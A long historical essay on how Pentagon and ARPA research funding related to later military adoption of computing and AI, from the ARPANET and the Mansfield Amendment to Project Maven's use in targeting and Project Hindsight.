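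Stephen Lukasik, who became ARPA's deputy director in 1967 and later its director, did connect the ARPANET with nuclear war. He wrote in 2011 that its goals included better command and control against nuclear threats and survivable control of American nuclear forces. His account deserves some weight, since he approved the money. But the early ARPANET linked research laboratories and had no role in nuclear command. More likely, Taylor wanted to connect his researchers, while Lukasik, who was more senior, saw what the armed forces might eventually gain from the network. They did benefit later, when the Defense Communications Agency took it over in 1975 and the Pentagon split off a separate part for military traffic in 1983.

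### Did the money redirect the science?

Historians have debated a broader version of this question, mostly about physics. In a 1987 article, the historian Paul Forman claimed that military money had changed what American physicists studied after the Second World War, drawing them toward devices and techniques, such as the maser, a forerunner of the laser, and away from understanding nature for its own sake. He thought physicists who believed they were using the military for their own ends were fooling themselves. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that Forman was assuming there was a purer physics from which the money had diverted people. Kevles argued that physics was what physicists did, and that much of what they did during the Cold War was tied to national security.

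Machine translation fits Forman's argument well. Researchers worked on Russian because the sponsors wanted to read Russian, and many left the subject when the money ran out. Rosenblatt's work fits it badly, since he began his project before the Navy paid for it and continued his brain research after the photo work ended. Tracing ships fell to his colleagues in Buffalo. Whether IPTO fits depends on how far back one looks. ARPA didn't give Licklider the idea of closer cooperation between people and computers, since he had called for it in a 1960 paper, two years before ARPA hired him. But he had developed the idea after working on SAGE, and partly with Air Force research money.

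*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) makes a stronger claim about AI, adopting Yarden Katz's argument that military patrons influenced the field's notion of intelligence. If intelligence means processing information to solve abstract puzzles, then recognizing objects for surveillance is a natural task for it. A history in *Communications of the ACM* agrees that early AI's entanglement with the military is hard to overlook, and notes that both Rosenblatt and Minsky took Navy money. But the two men had opposed ideas about how to make a machine intelligent, which weakens Katz's argument, because ONR probably would not have funded both if it had wanted to impose one notion of intelligence.

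Kevles's reply works better for AI than for physics, because physics had a long history before the Cold War and AI had almost none. Without military money, there would probably have been less AI rather than a purer version of it. His reply doesn't explain why some branches of AI grew faster than others. Papert later told that story as a fable in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website. Two sisters, one who builds minds from computer programs and one who builds them from neural networks, get on well until the wealthy Lord DARPA appears. The first sister then tries to have the other killed to keep his money to herself. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran likewise connects the rejection of neural networks with the rise of *symbolic AI*, which used explicit rules and symbols, and with that school's control over resources. On these accounts, competition among researchers caused much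 of the narrowing that Forman would attribute to the sponsors.

Paul Edwards instead argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that computing and Cold War strategy shaped each other. Computers made it seem possible to watch and control a worldwide conflict from a central screen, and the wish for that control brought in money for more computers. IPTO is a good example, since Licklider turned a problem about commanders into a program of interactive computing, and the Pentagon later adopted the resulting network. In *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, Irwin (2024) similarly interprets the CIA's perceptron tests as part of an effort to close the gap between recognizing an enemy target and responding to it, but the memos O'Connor found are more about overtime and unread film. Machine translation gives Edwards less support, because its sponsors wanted Russian documents in English throughout.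 His thesis is also hard to refute, since almost any long contact between a laboratory and a military office involves some influence in both directions. It is therefore more useful for explaining the period than for predicting which project would end up in military hands.

In *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), a history of IPTO that DARPA commissioned, Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill stress how much freedom the office gave its researchers. Its directors came from the research community, ran it with a very small staff, and backed good laboratories for years at a time. ONR treated Rosenblatt much the same way. The translation researchers had a narrower task and a customer waiting for results.

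Licklider's memo indicates that he gave researchers freedom because he expected it to produce what the military needed, and Norberg and O'Neill do not conclude that sponsors who left researchers alone had no military purpose. ONR gave Rosenblatt similar freedom with no clear use in view, so an outsider could not have told the two sponsors apart by how much freedom they gave. Licklider's approach also depended on not having to justify each project by its military use, as Congress began to require in 1969.

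## Did the 1969 law on military relevance make research descriptions more truthful?

In November 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research that had no clear military purpose. Officials then had to write down a purpose for every project, including some that had been running for more than a decade. The law gave outsiders much more to read, but it didn't help them much in telling a weapons plan from ordinary science, because almost every project passed.

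### The Mansfield Amendment

The rule is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. It was a single sentence in a U.S. defense authorization act, *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the use of funds authorized by the act for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Mansfield thought university science had become too dependent on the Pentagon, and wanted civilian agencies such as the NSF to fund work with no obvious military use. Opponents of the Vietnam War objected instead that professors were helping to fight it. In April 1969 protesters at Stanford seized an electronics laboratory and held it for nine days. Later that month the faculty senate in effect banned classified research from the campus, as Leslie (1993) recounts in *The Cold War and American Science*.

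That autumn, Harvard argued over the Cambridge Project, a Pentagon-funded plan to develop computer methods for the social sciences jointly with MIT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Social Science for Social Control* (1971), radicals attacked the project as counter-revolutionary, while liberals accepted that it was "value-neutral" basic research but had doubts about its funding. The faculty voted against Harvard joining as an institution but allowed individual professors to take part.

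Protests like these gave professors a reason to describe their work differently to different people. Physics Today reported in early 1970 that campus researchers worried about having to call their work militarily relevant, because militant students might then ask why they had been calling it "pure".

The strict rule covered only fiscal 1970 money. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it in October 1970 with a weaker rule, which required a project to have a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Congress added the weaker rule to the permanent code in 1988, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2011). Nearly any research has a potential relationship to something armed forces do, so a Secretary who wants to fund a project can easily find one.

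### How the Pentagon checked 6,600 projects

In December 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered managers to write a statement for each project, giving its purpose and the military function it served. Nobody defined "direct and apparent". Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out how the review had gone. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, delivered in June 1970, gives these results:

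| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for about 2 percent of that year's basic research money. Reviewers also disagreed about what the law meant. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics, and its final reviewers rejected 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 projects in astronomy, and a senior official then restored 73 of them.

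The Navy dropped a 14-year study of how diet prevents tooth decay, partly because most sailors didn't serve for long. The Air Force dropped a study of whistling swans that it had funded in the hope of preventing collisions with aircraft. Better wording could probably have saved both studies. Officials told GAO that "the proper phrases" could make almost any research look relevant.

ARPA could describe general research in military terms. It funded a $9.6 million project at two universities to build computer tools for behavioral scientists. GAO didn't name the project, but the description and the sums match the Cambridge Project. In *The Cambridge Project*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, Bruck had described it as promoting basic research in social science methods. The universities told ARPA that the tools would help scientists organize data and test theories. In its relevance statement,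 ARPA said that the tools could map harbors suitable for military use and keep track of spare parts. They could also search old reports for patterns that might have predicted the Cuban missile crisis, or show why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many aircraft.

GAO thought the project looked more suitable for the NSF. Both descriptions could be true, since a program that analyzes tables of data can handle data about harbors as easily as data about elections. But this is true of almost any general-purpose software, so ARPA could have written such a statement whatever it intended.

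ARPA's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, had another explanation for the agency's perfect score. He told Congress that he had reviewed every project in 1967 and 1968 and pushed the research toward defense before the law required it. This may well be part of the reason. But GAO found that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the armed services had and checked its statements less.

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, rejecting projects at about the 1970 rate would make the statements only slightly more informative. Suppose an agency has 1,000 projects and plans to obtain a weapon or other military system from 200 of them. Reviewers reject 65, all from the 800 projects without such a plan. An outsider then sees 935 approved statements, 200 of them for projects with a plan. The chance that an approved project has a plan is therefore 21.4 percent, up from 20 percent before the review. The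 likelihood ratio is 1.09, and at ARPA, where everything passed, it was exactly 1.

A rejection was much more informative. The Air Force disqualified 26 of the 27 projects in its nuclear physics program, on which it had spent about $12 million, and decided to phase the program out. That was good evidence the Air Force had no plans for the results.

### Two descriptions of the same contract

Graduate students at Stanford organized a course on what Pentagon money had done to the university. They examined all 111 of Stanford's Pentagon contracts active on February 9, 1971, of which 96 were for research ($12.6 million) and 15 were for development ($1.5 million). For each contract, they compared the professor's description of the work with the one the Pentagon's contract monitor had filed at the Defense Documentation Center, a central library of military research. They also interviewed officials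 and invited the professors to comment.

The group published its survey in 1971. Two of its members, Glantz and Albers, summarized the results in the journal *Science* in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (1974). They found that the professors saw themselves as searching for scientific truth, while the monitors often described the same work by its military use.

One contract paid for a study of amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms do not form a regular crystal. The physicist in charge, William Spicer, wanted to understand their electronic structure. The Army's description added that the way such materials give off electrons when light strikes them is "a crucial function" in night-viewing devices. Spicer objected that "absolutely no connection" could be made between his studies and that use. The Army Research Office's chief scientist told the students that "basic research,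 like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." He could see why Spicer objected but said he was wrong.

Spicer later softened his objection. He said that a contribution to night vision was very doubtful but could not be ruled out, and that it was no more likely to come from his Army project than from NSF-funded research. He had also submitted a paper on the project to an Army conference on night vision, where the director of the Night Vision Laboratory hoped that professors would "tailor research" to its needs. So the Army's interest was real, even if Spicer was right about the physics. An outsider judging intent should give more weight to the Army's hopes than to Spicer's doubts, though his doubts are probably a better guide to whether the Army would get a device.

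The Pentagon answered the survey in a September 1971 position paper. It pointed out that professors did not have to explain the military relevance of their proposals, whereas monitors wrote for officials who were screening projects for relevance. Accounts written on different forms for different readers would naturally differ. The Pentagon also conceded "some truth" in the allegation that the Mansfield Amendment had caused the differences.

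### Was the military purpose there all along?

Glantz and Albers, who were critics of the Pentagon's influence on universities, thought the services had always chosen research to fit their needs and that the law only made them write down their reasons. They did not think the monitors were inventing military purposes to satisfy Congress, though it could look that way. If they were right, the law did make the descriptions more truthful.

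The students had several kinds of evidence. Most of the Stanford contracts had begun before the law. The Pentagon received four to ten proposals for each one it funded, so it could pick those that suited it without asking any professor to change direction. It asked outside referees whether a proposal was good science, and scientists at a military laboratory whether the results would help them. Officials said a proposal needed a yes from both. The students also matched all but six of the contracts with a research objective that one of the services had listed. Spicer's contract monitor told them that the new statements expressed the same principles the Army had used before the law.

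This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Army's list of 51 objectives included "Ceramics for Structural Use", which was broad enough to match much of materials science. Officials also had an obvious reason to say they had always spent the money carefully. GAO read the files and found that the Army had renewed one mathematics project eight times with no sign that anyone had considered its military value. The Army had also supported research in algebraic topology for ten years, although none of the Army laboratories it consulted had called the work significant to the Army.

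The two studies also covered different projects. The Stanford contracts were still active in 1971, so they had passed the review, while GAO took its mathematics cases from projects rejected in the review. Each sample therefore favored its study's conclusion. Stanford was also atypical because it held $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969, the fourth-largest total of any university, according to Leslie. Most projects probably had an interested office somewhere in the armed services, and a minority had gone on for years without one.

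Even if Glantz and Albers were right about every research contract, an office's interest does not amount to strategic intent. The Army hoped Spicer's work would help with night vision, but it had not committed to building anything from it. The 15 development contracts, which made up about 11 percent of the money, are a better sign of intent because they came from the laboratories and commands responsible for equipment.

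Two of them supported devices that carry a signal as a sound wave along the surface of a crystal. Sound is much slower than radio, so the signal comes out late. An aircraft that receives a radar pulse, delays it and sends it back will seem farther away than it is. A delay of ten millionths of a second adds almost a mile to its apparent distance. A trade journal discussed these devices as a way to deceive enemy radars and mentioned components developed at Stanford. Here an outsider could have inferred the purpose from the type of contract and the journal article, without a relevance statement.

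The law had one lasting benefit for outsiders. By July 1972 the Pentagon's descriptions of its research were public, according to Science for the People's *Important Information for People Investigating War Research* (1972), a notice in an antiwar scientists' magazine. Anyone could then compare a professor's account with the sponsor's, as the Stanford students had done.

### What changed in AI

IPTO gave its AI laboratories unusual freedom in the 1960s, and their proposals reflected that freedom. In June 1969, five months before the law, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA for $1,975,859 to cover 18 months. Its scientific objectives included representing knowledge in a computer, searching efficiently for solutions, recognizing speech and modeling human thought. The introduction said that AI had important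 practical applications but didn't mention a military one.

By August 1973 the tone was different. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a draft report in McCarthy's computer files, promised in its abstract to identify "potential applications of concern to DoD" and to set milestones for reaching them, but its list of core scientific problems still began with search and representation. The description of the research seems to have changed more than the research itself. The strict rule can't fully explain this change, because it had lapsed almost three years earlier, but since January 1970 ARPA had also required a section on military relevance in every request for a new or extended project.

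Some people in the field thought the earlier arrangement had been less than honest. *Civilianizing Research* (1971), an unsigned draft in the same files, calls military support for pure research "partly a swindle" and partly payment for scientists' help with practical problems. It also calls Mansfield's effort a "witch-hunt". The draft puts most of Stanford's AI work in a separate class, "basic technological research", which aims to produce a capability rather than to satisfy curiosity. This describes much of AI fairly well, and it suggests why the argument over pure and military research was so hard to settle, since a capability such as speech recognition has military uses even if no one is planning any.

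George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted more than a paragraph that made research sound relevant. He asked researchers to explain in plain language what they were trying to do, who would care if they succeeded, what it would cost and how DARPA could test their progress. Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, warned the AI laboratories that spring that Heilmeier wanted things such as computers that could read Morse code through noise and pick out key words in a stream of speech.

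These demands were more informative than the relevance statements because a project could fail to meet them. Intelligence agencies listen to Morse code and speech, so the work had an identifiable user, and a test would show whether the machine worked. The National Research Council describes a broad shift in DARPA's support over these decades, from fundamental research at a few centers to applied research tied to military uses.

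### The speech program that met its target

The Speech Understanding Research program ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. Lawrence Roberts, then head of IPTO, believed speech would be a far better way to communicate with computers than typing. ARPA asked a group of experts whether they could build a machine in three years that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise. They said no, but thought an easier version might be possible in five years.

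William Woods, whose company held one of the contracts, explained the difficulty at a November 1975 workshop (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975). Experts who tried to identify speech sounds from pictures of the sound waves alone got about 25 percent wrong. When they could also look up possible words in the vocabulary and consider which ones made sense together, they identified 96 percent of the words, so a computer would need the same kind of help.

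Carnegie Mellon's Harpy got that help from a map of every sentence it was allowed to hear. The task was to find documents by voice. After "list papers by", for example, only certain words could follow, so the computer didn't have to consider its whole vocabulary. On average it had about 33 words to choose from at each point. It compared many paths through the map with the incoming sound, kept the best one and its close rivals, and discarded the rest. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, set the results beside the original target:

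| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in September 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Sentences whose meaning it got wrong | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computation for each second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget". But the target was set for a computer much faster than any the laboratory had. Harpy ran on a PDP-10 that carried out fewer than half a million instructions a second, so it needed about three minutes or more to process a three-second sentence. Harpy also could not understand anything outside its map.

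DARPA did not continue the program at anything like the same level. At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before Harpy's successful demonstration, the program's manager at IPTO, Major David Carlstrom, already expected it to end in a year and the funding to fall. He blamed tight budgets and the lack of anyone to champion speech research. The program was still running then, although popular histories of AI claim that DARPA canceled it in 1974 because it was disappointed with the results.

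The other speakers at the workshop suggest a further reason. The Navy was using a commercial machine to train air traffic controllers, who have to speak in set phrases. The machine recognized about 45 phrases as whole units, and the trainers reported 95 to 100 percent accuracy. A researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration was getting similar results with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. These users didn't need a machine that understood sentences, and one of the Navy trainers said his group was not in "the speech understanding research business".

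After hearing the Navy's presentation, Carlstrom said he wished he had known about the Navy's work a year or two earlier, because the two groups might have worked together. Under ARPA's rules, the speech program must have had a statement of military relevance from the beginning, yet four years later its manager was still discovering who in the armed forces might use the results. A sponsor that had planned to field such a machine would have found its users much sooner and had a reason to keep paying when Harpy met the target.

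In November 1976 the Defense Science Board (1976), which advised the Pentagon, told the Secretary of Defense that the department needed to rebuild its relationship with university scientists. DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s.

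## Did research funding foreshadow the military AI of Project Maven?

In the early 2000s the Pentagon's best-known AI research was on self-driving vehicles, software assistants for commanders and computer searches for terrorists. But the first modern AI that American forces used widely in war found people and vehicles in drone video. The Pentagon began this effort, Project Maven, in 2017, using methods developed largely with money from civilian agencies and technology companies. Someone who read only the Pentagon's research calls could have learned that surveillance video was a problem, but would probably have guessed wrong about how and when the armed forces would tackle it.

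### Driverless vehicles

In the 1980s DARPA promised the armed services specific machines under a program called Strategic Computing. One was a self-driving vehicle for the Army, but the Army never got one it could use. In October 2000, Congress set a goal in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, *Public Law 106–398* (2000), that a third of the aircraft used for strikes deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010. The act set the same goal for ground combat vehicles by 2015, but the Army's tanks still had crews that year.

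The law is weaker evidence of what the government wanted than it looks, because supporting it required little sacrifice. It set no penalty for missing its goals, and no service had to give up a tank or a bomber to meet them.

DARPA tried to speed up the research with prizes, partly to attract people who had never worked for the Pentagon. It wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in dangerous jobs such as driving supply convoys.

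| Contest | Course | Result | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 vehicles finished, and the best went 7.5 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished, with Stanford's first in 6 hours 53 minutes | $2 million |
| November 2007 | A mock city with moving traffic | Six of 11 vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's team won | $2 million |

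Stanford's car, Stanley, averaged about 19 miles an hour. Its lasers measured the ground close to the car. The software recorded the color of ground the lasers had found to be flat, then looked for the same color farther ahead in the camera's picture. This let Stanley find clear road well beyond the range of its lasers and drive faster.

The first large use of this research was civilian. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and several members of the Carnegie Mellon team, and began building driverless cars in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while the Army was still testing driverless supply trucks. The law and the prizes were accurate signs of military interest, but not of who would first use the technology on a large scale.

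The military did use unmanned aircraft in war in these years, though people on the ground flew them by remote control. DARPA's funding had foreshadowed these aircraft more clearly. In a joint program with the Navy, the agency paid for Amber, a drone that stayed in the air for more than 38 hours in 1988 and led to the Predator, according to a history on DARPA's website. The cameras on Predators and other drones later created the problem Project Maven was supposed to solve.

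### An assistant for commanders and a search for terrorists

In 2003 DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program. Its largest project was led by SRI International, which had built the robot Shakey when it was the Stanford Research Institute. The aim was to build software that would learn a person's habits and take over chores such as sorting email and arranging meetings. DARPA wanted PAL to speed up military decisions, reduce the need for large command staffs and allow smaller command posts that would be harder to attack. DARPA also worked with military users to turn the prototypes into tools for operations.

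PAL's best-known descendant is Siri, a consumer product. SRI used some of what it had learned from PAL to set up a company of that name. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone the following year.

Total Information Awareness, which DARPA began in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, was more controversial. The agency wanted to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Many people objected to the surveillance this would involve, and in September 2003 Congress cut off funding and closed the DARPA office in charge.

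The law that cut the program's funding also let work on tools for foreign intelligence continue under a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the program had moved, under new names, to a research group at the National Security Agency. The public cut was good evidence of what Congress would accept from DARPA, but outsiders could not reliably infer from it what the intelligence agencies wanted.

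### From an order to a war zone in eight months

Watching a drone's video around the clock takes at least three analysts working eight-hour shifts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military never had enough analysts, and some drone footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Satellites posed the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year to review its images as they arrived.

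In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new team to apply AI to drone video. Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on more than 200 interviews, told The Wire China that the order defined the project very narrowly. She describes the real aim as putting AI "at the heart of how America makes war". If that is right, the order understated the Pentagon's ambitions, whereas the relevance statements of 1970 had often exaggerated the military value of research.

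Congress provided money within two months, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the software was in use by December. It relied on *deep learning*, which trains a neural network with many layers. People first draw boxes around the trucks and buildings in thousands of pictures and label each one. The network predicts what is in each picture, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. After enough rounds, the network can draw boxes on video that wasn't used in training, and an analyst checks them.

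The team first sent the software to special operations troops in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes in a passage quoted by Lawfare. Even a low error rate can make such software a nuisance. If it checks one frame of video every second and wrongly marks a vehicle in 1 percent of frames, the operator gets 36 false alarms an hour. A contractor kept working with the troops, and over time they found that the software could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles.

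The Pentagon's persistence after this failure is better evidence of its intent than the original order, because a sponsor that was only curious about deep learning could have stopped in Somalia, having learned what it wanted to know.

### Who paid for deep learning

Deep learning grew out of the same idea as Rosenblatt's perceptron, which changed its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. A network with many layers is harder to correct because it isn't obvious which earlier weights caused the mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a solution called *backpropagation*, which works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. ONR helped pay for this research, so the Navy had a part in deep learning 31 years before Project Maven.

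Most of the later support came from elsewhere. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten numbers, and banks used them to process checks. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly to avoid depending on Pentagon money, and Canadian public agencies supported the work there. In a 2012 contest, programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. A network built by Hinton and two students missed it about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the nearest rival. The students had trained their network on two graphics processors made for video games.

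Companies then took over much of the research. Google hired all three in 2013, and two years later it released TensorFlow, a free set of tools for building such networks. The Pentagon wanted Google's work with TensorFlow for Maven.

In the mid-2000s, DARPA also paid LeCun and others to try a neural network on an off-road robot, and in 2009 it began a program called Deep Learning, which supported researchers at Stanford among others. These efforts were modest compared with what technology companies were spending by 2017. They showed that DARPA was interested in deep learning, but it was one of many methods that interested the agency.

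Another DARPA program, Mind's Eye, came closer to Maven's purpose. In March 2010 the agency asked researchers for a "smart camera" that could report what was happening in front of it, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. DARPA described the military problem well but doubted the approach that would soon work best on it. According to Widder and colleagues, the agency complained in its call that computer vision relied on statistics drawn from standard sets of images, and asked for software that could also reason about what it saw. Two and a half years later the Toronto network won with that statistical approach, using a far larger standard set of images than most researchers had used before.

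Other Pentagon offices doubted deep learning for longer. Widder and colleagues found that in 2017 and 2018, as the Maven team was taking deep learning to Somalia, calls for basic research still cited its "crippling fragility", and several ruled out proposals that used it. An outsider reading these calls could easily have concluded that the armed forces weren't ready to use deep learning.

The research offices may have been right, since the troops in Somalia had trouble with the software too. But a research office funds work on what a technology can't yet do, so it has reason to stress the flaws whatever the rest of the Pentagon is planning. An intelligence unit with thousands of hours of unwatched video may accept a flawed tool if it saves some time. Criticism of a technology in a call for research proposals therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the armed forces will use it.

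### The Google protest

Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor to a smaller company, ECS Federal, so a search of Pentagon contracts for Google's name would not have found the work. Most Google employees learned of it only in early 2018. After reporters revealed Google's role that March, the company said its software flagged images for people to review and was meant only for "non-offensive uses".

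More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven and to promise never to build technology for war, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in 2025.

The employees turned out to be right about where Maven was heading. They reasoned from the fact that their company was supplying a named military user with software for a particular job, rather than from a research grant, and they thought software that finds people for an analyst could also find them for a weapon. Google's description may also have been honest, since Work's order was about helping analysts with video. It was accurate about that first use but a poor guide to later ones.

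Google's departure revealed little about the Pentagon's intentions because other companies continued the work, mainly Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data. CSIS says Palantir became involved shortly after Google left, but *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), lists it among the companies in the original pilot.

### From drone video to targets in Iran

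Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It puts drone video, satellite pictures, troop records and supply information on one map (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which the vision software draws a yellow box around a possible target. When the user selects the target, the system compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and how soon they could strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same steps had once taken eight or nine separate systems.

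In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. DARPA had wanted smaller command staffs when it started PAL two decades earlier, so PAL's stated aims were a fair guide to what the armed forces would eventually buy, but not to which software would do it. Even the language models that Palantir later added to Maven came from a company, Anthropic.

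The system grew quickly. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive* (2026) is the table's source for the contracts and the March 2026 order, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) is its source for the system's spread by that month. The number of users in 2025 is from CSIS, and the latest count is from Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American military operations, and most of them cover one region of the world.

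| Date | Money or official status | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract worth up to $480 million | Five combatant commands planned |
| May 2025 | Limit raised to nearly $1.3 billion | More than 20,000 users |
| January 2026 | No change | About 50,000 users |
| March 2026 | Order to make it a *program of record*, with its own line in the defense budget | Every combatant command |
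| September 2026 | Deadline for that change | More than 100,000 users |

In October 2026, a new license opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that only certain Marine units could use it before then, and only on a secret network.

The armed forces have used Maven's software to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, according to Toh and Ayoub. Its largest known use came in the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Officials told reporters that it helped identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and Stanley credited it with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days.

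Most of these totals come from people with an interest in the system's success. The totals don't show how many of the targets analysts would have found anyway, or how many were mistakes. Toh and Ayoub warn that many claims about military AI remain untested, and that officers who are supposed to check a computer's suggestions may become too willing to accept them. The figures are still more than enough to establish the narrower point that deep learning has become part of how American forces fight.

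Outsiders have recently lost access to some information about Maven. In the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, the Pentagon office that runs Maven became the Super Intelligence Office. By late November, its website listed only its two top officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

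### What could have given warning?

For Maven, officials started with a problem in the field and looked for companies that could already help with it. The Pentagon's budget categories describe this route poorly because they follow a result from basic research through applied research to a prototype. Funding for operations came first, and there was no new basic research program to signal that it was coming.

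The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over part of Maven in 2023 and made it a program of record, six years after the project began. The order to do the same for the Maven Smart System came in 2026, when the system was already in use in the Iran war. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven probably would not have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier, because it thrived on having so little structure. If Probasco is right, outsiders who wait for a separate budget line may miss the military software that spreads fastest.

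Work's order was a much better sign. It specified a problem, a team and a type of technology, and money followed within weeks. But it came only about eight months before the software reached a war zone. Observers had about seven years' notice of SAGE from Lincoln Laboratory, because the Air Force had to design the system's computers and construct buildings for them. The Maven team could start with software and chips that companies were already making.

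The earlier public signs of Maven lay outside the Pentagon's research budget. The problem of unwatched drone video was public knowledge by the early 2010s, and the 2012 contest showed that computers were getting much better at recognizing objects. From late 2015, Work also argued in speeches that AI would be central to keeping the American military ahead of Russia and China. Speeches are weak evidence of intent, and the contest was no evidence of it at all. But a pressing military need and a commercial technology that might meet it together gave more reason to expect something like Maven than any university grant did.

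Even a large operational contract can show what the military wants without being a reliable sign that it will have it soon. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that would use AI to show soldiers information about their surroundings. According to Toh and Ayoub, Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons.

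## Which funding patterns have come before militarization, and how often?

SAGE and Project Maven show how research can become a military system, but two examples can't show how often this happens. The Pentagon, the NSF and congressional auditors have tried to measure that since the 1960s. Several of their studies started from successes, so they can't show how much research was never used. A comparison of twelve computing and AI projects helps a little, because it includes six that the armed forces never adopted. All twelve had a stated military purpose, so that purpose didn't help predict adoption. A better sign in this small group was that the intended users were putting their own money or staff into the project.

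### Working back from weapons

In 1965 the Pentagon began Project Hindsight to find out whether its research money had produced better weapons. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each one with an older model that did the same job and looked for science or technology that the older model lacked. Then they searched files and interviewed people to find out who had first conceived and tested each idea. They traced 710 of these steps, which they called events, according to the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969). The teams had about three months for each system and probably found between a third and a half of the events that a longer search would have found.

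Most events were modest, such as the development of a stronger steel for the howitzer's barrel. Five to seven events made the howitzer much lighter and extended its range by about 40 percent. Turning the Minuteman I missile into the Minuteman II took about 50, and a new sea mine took more than 100. Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 *Science* article, *Project Hindsight*, reported that only 10 percent of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the older weapons 10 to 20 years earlier.

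Of the 710 events, 9 percent were science and 91 percent were technology. In 61 percent of cases the researchers were trying to meet the requirements of a specific weapon, and in another 27 percent they were working on a technical need shared by a class of weapons. Basic research aimed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach system development, while some basic research without such an aim took 20 years or more.

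Some research came after the decision to build a weapon. About 60 percent of the research events behind the Minuteman II happened after its development had started, as did 41 percent of those behind Lance, a battlefield missile. In these cases the weapon program created the demand for research, so an outsider looking for early signs in the research budget would have found many of them only after development was under way.

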